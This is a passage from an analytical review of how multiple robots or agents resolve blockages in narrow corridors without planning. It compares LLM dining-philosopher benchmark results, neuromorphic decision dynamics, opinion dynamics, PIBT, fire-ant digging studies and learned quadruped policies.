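
Mistral-Small deadlocked in only 17% of runs, but none of its agents ever ate. The scoring formula gave 1 point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, with small deductions for idling and unequal shares. Mistral-Small averaged 0.83, close to the 0.87 of Claude Opus 4.7. Another model produced no commands that the software could read, so its agents did nothing, and it scored a perfect 1.0. Robots that stand still in front of a corridor would do equally well on a test that counts only collisions or one kind of blockage.

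### From the table to the corridor

The philosophers at the table and the robots in the corridor both face a tie when they act at once, so an ordering rule or several rounds of messages before anybody acts should help in both cases. Taking turns should help more in the corridor, where the second robot can see the first one's move. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in only 10% of runs with ten philosophers, because ten philosophers can leave the forks in many more arrangements, but that result doesn't carry over to a corridor with only two robots.

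The dining philosophers problem is also easier in one respect, because a philosopher only has to put down a fork to give way, while a robot may have to back up many steps. This makes the problem a poor test of short-sighted planning. Broken promises are also more dangerous in a corridor than at the table. With three rounds of messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash did what it had announced only 76% of the time. Before relying on another robot's promise to yield, a robot should check that the other is holding back.

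Talking also takes time. Three rounds of messages and a decision require four replies from a language model. If each reply takes two seconds, a robot approaching at one metre per second covers eight metres before it has a decision, so it has to start the exchange well before reaching the corridor or stop and wait. Comparing robot numbers instead takes one short message from each robot.

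## Can agents pass without planning?

Three rules are enough to get two agents out of a face-to-face blockage without planning or messages. Suppose B starts late in the five-cell corridor, so that A stands in cell 3 beside the recess and B stands in cell 4. Both agents follow the same rules:

1. If the other agent is in the next cell and there is a recess beside you, step into the recess.
2. If you are in the recess, stay there until the other agent has gone by.
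3. Otherwise, step towards your goal if the next cell is free, and wait if it is not.

A steps into the recess, B drives through cells 3 and 2, and then A comes out and drives on. A makes way for B even though neither agent remembers anything or plans ahead.

The rules fail if the agents start at the same time, because they don't determine which agent enters cell 3 first. To pass without planning or messages, the agents also need a way to break this tie. Sinhmar and colleagues designed their controller, neuromorphic decision dynamics, to break it using only the robots' motion.

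### How a small lead grows

Each robot keeps two internal numbers. The decision *z* is positive when the robot is inclined to speed up and negative when it is inclined to slow down. The attention *u* sets how strongly the robot responds to a conflict. They change according to two equations:

τ<sub>z</sub> d*z*/d*t* = −ρ<sub>z</sub>*z* + tanh(*uh*)

τ<sub>u</sub> d*u*/d*t* = −ρ<sub>u</sub>*u* + *u*<sub>0</sub> + κ*z*²

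In the first equation, the term −ρ<sub>z</sub>*z* pulls the decision back to zero. The other term pushes it up or down according to *h*, the evidence about who should go first, and tanh keeps this push between −1 and 1. In the second equation, attention decays at the rate ρ<sub>u</sub> towards a resting level set by *u*<sub>0</sub>, and κ*z*² raises it as the decision moves away from zero in either direction. The constants τ<sub>z</sub> and τ<sub>u</sub> set how slowly the decision and attention respond. The robot then follows its planned path, driving faster or slower than its normal speed according to *z*.

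The robot gets its evidence from estimated arrival times. It extends its own and its neighbour's current motion in straight lines, finds the stretch of each path where they could come too close, and estimates when each will enter its stretch. The value *h* is positive if the robot is due first, negative if the neighbour is, and zero in a tie. The robot multiplies *h* by a "pressure" between 0 and 1 that measures how serious the conflict is. With several neighbours, it averages the results, giving more weight to serious conflicts and to those in which it is due second.

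Suppose A and B are both two seconds from such a stretch, and a decision of *z* changes a robot's speed by a fraction 0.25*z*. If A leans towards going by a small amount *z* and B leans towards yielding by the same amount, A's arrival time falls by 0.5*z* seconds and B's rises by 0.5*z*, so the gap between them is *z* seconds. With a pressure of 0.9, an attention of 1.5 and a sensitivity of 2 per second of gap, A's evidence pushes its decision up with a strength of 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.7 times *z*. If ρ<sub>z</sub> is 1, the pull back to zero is only 1 times *z*, so the lean grows. If τ<sub>z</sub> is half a second and the motors respond at once, a small lean grows about thirtyfold in a second.

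If both robots lean the same way, the gap stays at zero and the lean fades because nothing sustains it. Only a difference between the robots can grow. When the pressure is 0.05, even a difference fades, because the push has a strength of only 0.15. Robots that will pass at a safe distance therefore keep their normal speeds. When a conflict is serious, the feedback makes joint indecision unstable, whereas a control barrier function can hold two robots in a stable balance between the goal and the constraint.

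### What the guarantee requires

Sinhmar and colleagues proved that robots using this controller never come closer than the safe distance, settle on a consistent order and clear all their conflicts in finite time. The guarantee needs no messages, common clock or priorities, and it covers groups of any finite size. It holds under these conditions:

- Every robot cooperates and uses the controller.
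- The robots can resolve the conflict by changing speed, and whichever leads can keep moving.
- Their paths cross at an angle that is not too close to zero, which excludes head-on encounters.
- Delays, tracking errors and stopping distances stay within known limits.
- The robots detect each other early enough to settle the order before they get close to the crossing.
- Some small difference between the robots starts the process.

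The last condition agrees with the symmetry proof. In an exactly symmetric state, *h* is zero for both robots, and if both decisions are also zero, they stay at zero. Sinhmar and colleagues argue that this is practically impossible in real robots, because unequal distances, measurement noise or slightly different update times break the symmetry.

Early detection can require a long sensing range. Their practical guide suggests adding the robot's stopping distance to the distance it travels during its sensing delay plus five times its slowest response time. For a robot moving at one metre per second with a stopping distance of half a metre, a sensing delay of 0.1 seconds and a slowest response time of 0.4 seconds, the total is 2.6 metres. If the safe distance is 0.7 metres and the paths cross at right angles, the robots need to detect each other from about 4.7 metres away.

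Head-on encounters are excluded because of the geometry. The stretch where two robots could come too close begins *s*/sin α before the crossing, where *s* is the safe distance and α is the angle between the paths. With a safe distance of 0.7 metres, this is 0.7 metres at a right angle but 8 metres when the paths are five degrees from head-on. In an exact head-on meeting the stretch has no end, so the robots cannot take turns on it by changing speed. For this case, including a head-on conflict in a narrow corridor, the guide has the robot request a new path from its planner.

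With the new controller, every robot reached its goal without coming too close to another in all 250 simulated runs, which covered 50 random scenarios each with 4, 8, 12, 24 and 32 robots. ORCA, control barrier functions and another method, LivePoint, all did worse. In a crowded scenario where 15 robots swapped places across a circle, the new controller produced no collisions, while the other methods produced between 6 and 16 colliding pairs. The random scenarios had a minimum crossing angle of 70 degrees, so they tested the controller where it works best.

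The researchers also ran six small wheeled robots on straight routes that crossed. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and the robots exchanged no messages. Each robot's starting position differed by 0.8 to 2.5 centimetres between two runs of the same crossing, and one robot went first in one run and last in the other. No fixed priority could have produced both orders, and the result fits the claim that the controller amplifies tiny differences.

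Whether the controller counts as reactive depends on how strict the definition is. It projects the present motion forward, as velocity obstacles do, but it does not plan a sequence of its own future moves. It has memory because the decision and the attention persist for a while, and Sinhmar and colleagues note that the same observation can produce different responses depending on what came before. That memory stabilises a choice once the robots have made it, which a memoryless policy may fail to do under noise.

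### Forming an opinion about the order

The controller builds on an older model, nonlinear opinion dynamics, in which agents' preferences reinforce one another until the agents agree. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (Alghamdi and Park, 2025) applies that model to a corridor with room for one robot. Each robot holds an opinion about every possible order of passage, so it holds two opinions when there are two robots and 24 when there are four.

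The robots send no messages, so they infer each other's opinions from movement. For every order, a path planner computes how all the robots would move. Each second, a robot compares these paths with what the others have just done. If another robot's movement fits an order well, the robot raises its own opinion of that order. It then picks an order at random, weighted toward those it rates more highly, and follows its own part of the plan for that order.

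In simulations with two to four robots, and at least 40 runs per scenario, the success rate was close to 100%. It fell to 0% when each robot treated all the others as fixed obstacles. That comparison removes both the joint plan and the inference, so it doesn't show which of them the robots needed. When the researchers set the robots' initial opinions to favour whichever robot was closest to the entrance, that robot went first in all 30 runs of one scenario.

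The robots in this method rely on observation and chance instead of messages, but they still plan. They also need to know one another's destinations, and they all share the same precomputed maps of joint movements. The method therefore supports the argument's conclusion if "anticipation" includes guessing other robots' intentions from their movements.

### Pushing another agent back

PIBT, short for Priority Inheritance with Backtracking, makes agents retreat although it looks only one step ahead. Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019), in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, designed it for warehouses with hundreds of robots. An agent's priority is the number of steps since it was last at its goal, plus a small fraction that differs for every agent and so prevents ties. At each time step, the agents choose their next cells as follows:

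1. The agent with the highest priority picks the neighbouring cell closest to its goal.
2. If another agent stands there, that agent inherits the higher priority and must choose next. It may not swap places with the agent pushing it.
3. If its way out is also occupied, it pushes the next agent in the same way.
4. An agent with nowhere to go reports failure. The agent that pushed it then tries its next-best cell, or stays where it is.

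An agent can thus move away from its goal without calculating that the retreat will help it get there. A planner must look at least two steps ahead to justify even the shortest retreat in the five-cell corridor, but this agent retreats because the other one has priority.

In that corridor, however, PIBT makes the wrong retreat. Suppose A has the higher priority and both agents start at the same time.

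| After step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 | cell 5 |
| 1 | cell 2 | cell 4 |
| 2 | cell 3 | cell 4 (waits) |
| 3 | cell 4 | cell 5 (pushed back) |
| 4 and later | cell 4 | cell 5 |

A pushes B into the dead end, which is also A's goal. B has nowhere left to go, and A prefers to stay one cell from its goal rather than back away. The recess would have solved the problem, but A pushed B away from it. Both priorities rise by one at every step, so A's stays higher and nothing changes. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) identifies the same weakness, an order of priority that never changes at a dead end.

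Okumura and colleagues proved that every agent eventually reaches its goal if every two neighbouring cells lie on a loop that visits no cell twice. On such a map, a chain of pushes can always succeed, because the last agent in the chain can move into the cell that the first is leaving. The agent with the highest priority therefore gets closer to its goal at every step. Once it arrives, its priority drops and another agent has the highest priority. The total time is at most the longest distance on the map multiplied by the number of agents, so two agents on a ring of ten cells need at most ten steps. The agents may not all be at their goals at the same moment, which is acceptable in a warehouse where robots keep getting new errands.

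A corridor that is the only link between two rooms lacks the loops that guarantee success, but PIBT can still succeed there. If A pushes B all the way out into an open room, B can step aside.

The lack of foresight also makes PIBT wasteful. *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) points out that the highest-priority agent takes its preferred move even if that delays all the others, so the results can be arbitrarily bad. PIBT also assumes that an agent leaves its cell as soon as another pushes it. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) explains that this assumption fails for robots that must turn on the spot before they can drive away, and proposes a modified version of PIBT.

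PIBT removes most of the need for foresight, but the agents must still coordinate. They need a shared order of priority, and each has to learn whether the agent it is pushing can move. If the agents run the method themselves, they must exchange requests and answers, whereas a central program running it computes a joint plan one step long.

### Idle ants and timely retreats

Fire ants dig tunnels so narrow that two-way traffic could easily clog them, yet clogs are rare. In *Collective clog control*, Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues (2018) watched groups of about 30 ants dig in wet glass beads for 48 hours. The tunnels were about one body length wide and had no lanes.

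A few ants did most of the work. Between 22% and 31% never entered the tunnel, depending on how wet the beads were. Among the rest, the Gini coefficient was 0.75, where 0 means all work equally and 1 means one does everything. When the researchers removed the busiest ants, others took over and the distribution stayed the same. Ants also turned back without a load on 18% to 26% of their trips in the first three hours, often because others were crowding the end of the tunnel.

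To test whether this helped, Aguilar and colleagues simulated ants in a tunnel two cells wide. A program that searched for the fastest way to divide the work found an unequal split like that of the real ants. With an unequal workload, a little turning back was enough to speed up digging, while equally active ants had to turn back more often to benefit. In a simpler model of a single-lane tunnel, one ant at a time worked best, because a second ant can't reach the end and gets in the way of the first.

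The researchers then tested each habit separately with up to four digging robots in a tunnel three robot widths across. In some groups, the robots went straight back in after every load. In others, they had unequal chances of entering, and in a third set, they turned round if they had not reached the digging site within a set time. With four robots, each change increased the amount of digging. Unequal activity made clogs rarer, and turning back made them shorter.

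The robots that turned back did so on a timer, so they didn't need to predict traffic. But their task was easier than passing in a corridor in one important way. A digger that turns back loses one trip, and the group can do well even if some members never get in. A robot with an errand at the far end must eventually get through. If two robots keep turning back from opposite ends, they may avoid a clog without either reaching its goal.

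### Robots that learned to wait

In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to cross crowded places without messages, maps or a central planner. Each robot knows the direction of its goal and sees the others only through a forward-facing depth camera. The policy receives the camera image at 16 by 12 pixels. All the robots run the same policy. They trained together in simulation, and the researchers then ran the policy on six real robots without further training.

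Two teams of three robots approached each other from opposite ends of a narrow bridge. All the robots moved to their right and passed. The training objective didn't specify a side, so the robots had learned a convention. The bridge must have had room for two robots, since they passed side by side, and keeping right on a bridge that wide doesn't require them to take different roles.

Four robots starting on the same side of a gap wide enough for only one went through in turn, slowing down or pausing for one another. In other crowded places, robots often stopped in an open area until the narrow way ahead was clear. These tests cover the doorway case, but none had two robots meet head-on in a single lane where one must back up.

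In simulation, the policy also worked in much larger groups. Up to 512 robots crossed a maze of intersecting paths within five minutes, with fewer than 3% failing. Some failures happened when a robot saw another come into view, suddenly backed away and caused a collision. A policy trained with only one robot at a time had learned to avoid obstacles but had never encountered another robot trying to get through, and it did worse in the same maze, especially in larger groups.

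### Foresight acquired in training

Zhang and colleagues call the robots' policy reactive, which mostly fits the definition used here because the robot does not plan ahead while it walks. But the policy does have memory, since its network carries 192 numbers from one camera image to the next. These could record, for example, that another robot has just left the field of view.

Training, however, did take later steps into account. The researchers ran the simulation for 80 steps at a time, or about 1.3 seconds, and calculated how each velocity command had affected the robot's later positions. If a command led to a near-collision a second later, training made similar commands less likely. The trained robot can therefore slow down before a conflict without predicting it.

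It is harder to say how much of the waiting depends on considering later rewards. The training objective penalised low speed, but it also penalised moving towards anything less than a metre away, so pausing close to another robot had an immediate benefit. Only a pause further back needs a later benefit to explain it. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their policy with one trained to consider only the present step, which would have separated the effects of immediate and later benefits.

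These policies are counterexamples to the claim that agents need foresight, if the claim is about what an agent computes during the encounter. A defender of the claim could say that such policies still contain foresight. Whoever wrote the three rules for the recess knew that stepping aside would let the other agent through, and one could even say that evolution supplied the foresight of the ants. But the claim has content only on the first reading, because if any rule that works counts as foresight, the claim can never be wrong.

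The difference between planning and a trained policy matters when the surroundings change. If the recess is ten cells back instead of two, a planner with a long enough horizon can find it on the map. A trained policy will back up that far only if its training prepared it for such retreats. Zhang and colleagues report that dead ends in mazes remain a problem for their robots. A trained policy takes less computation to use, since the robot only has to run a small network, but it covers a limited range of situations.

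### Which premises survive

The first two premises hold. Some passages do fit only one agent at a time, and whenever the agents in these studies got through such a passage, they took different roles. One sped up while another slowed down, or one went in while another waited.

The third premise, that identical reactive agents cannot take different roles, is true for exact ties but false for most real encounters. Sinhmar and colleagues' guarantee depends on a small difference between the robots, as the symmetry proof requires. But their robots needed only the differences present in any real encounter, and they had no messages or plan for who would go first. This also refutes the conclusion for crossings and for doorways that robots approach at an angle to each other.

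The fourth premise is false because reactive agents can give up ground. Agents following the three rules or PIBT retreat without calculating that it will help, and so do the digging robots. But they have no way to choose a good retreat in an unfamiliar place. PIBT, for example, pushes B away from the recess and into a dead end.

The case against planning is therefore weaker when two robots meet head-on in a single-lane corridor. Sinhmar and colleagues use a planner for this encounter, and Alghamdi and Park plan from the start. The closest test of a trained, memoryless policy is the earlier one by Bettini and colleagues. Their identical robots learned to use a recess, but they relied on exchanging positions and velocities and were unreliable outside simulation.
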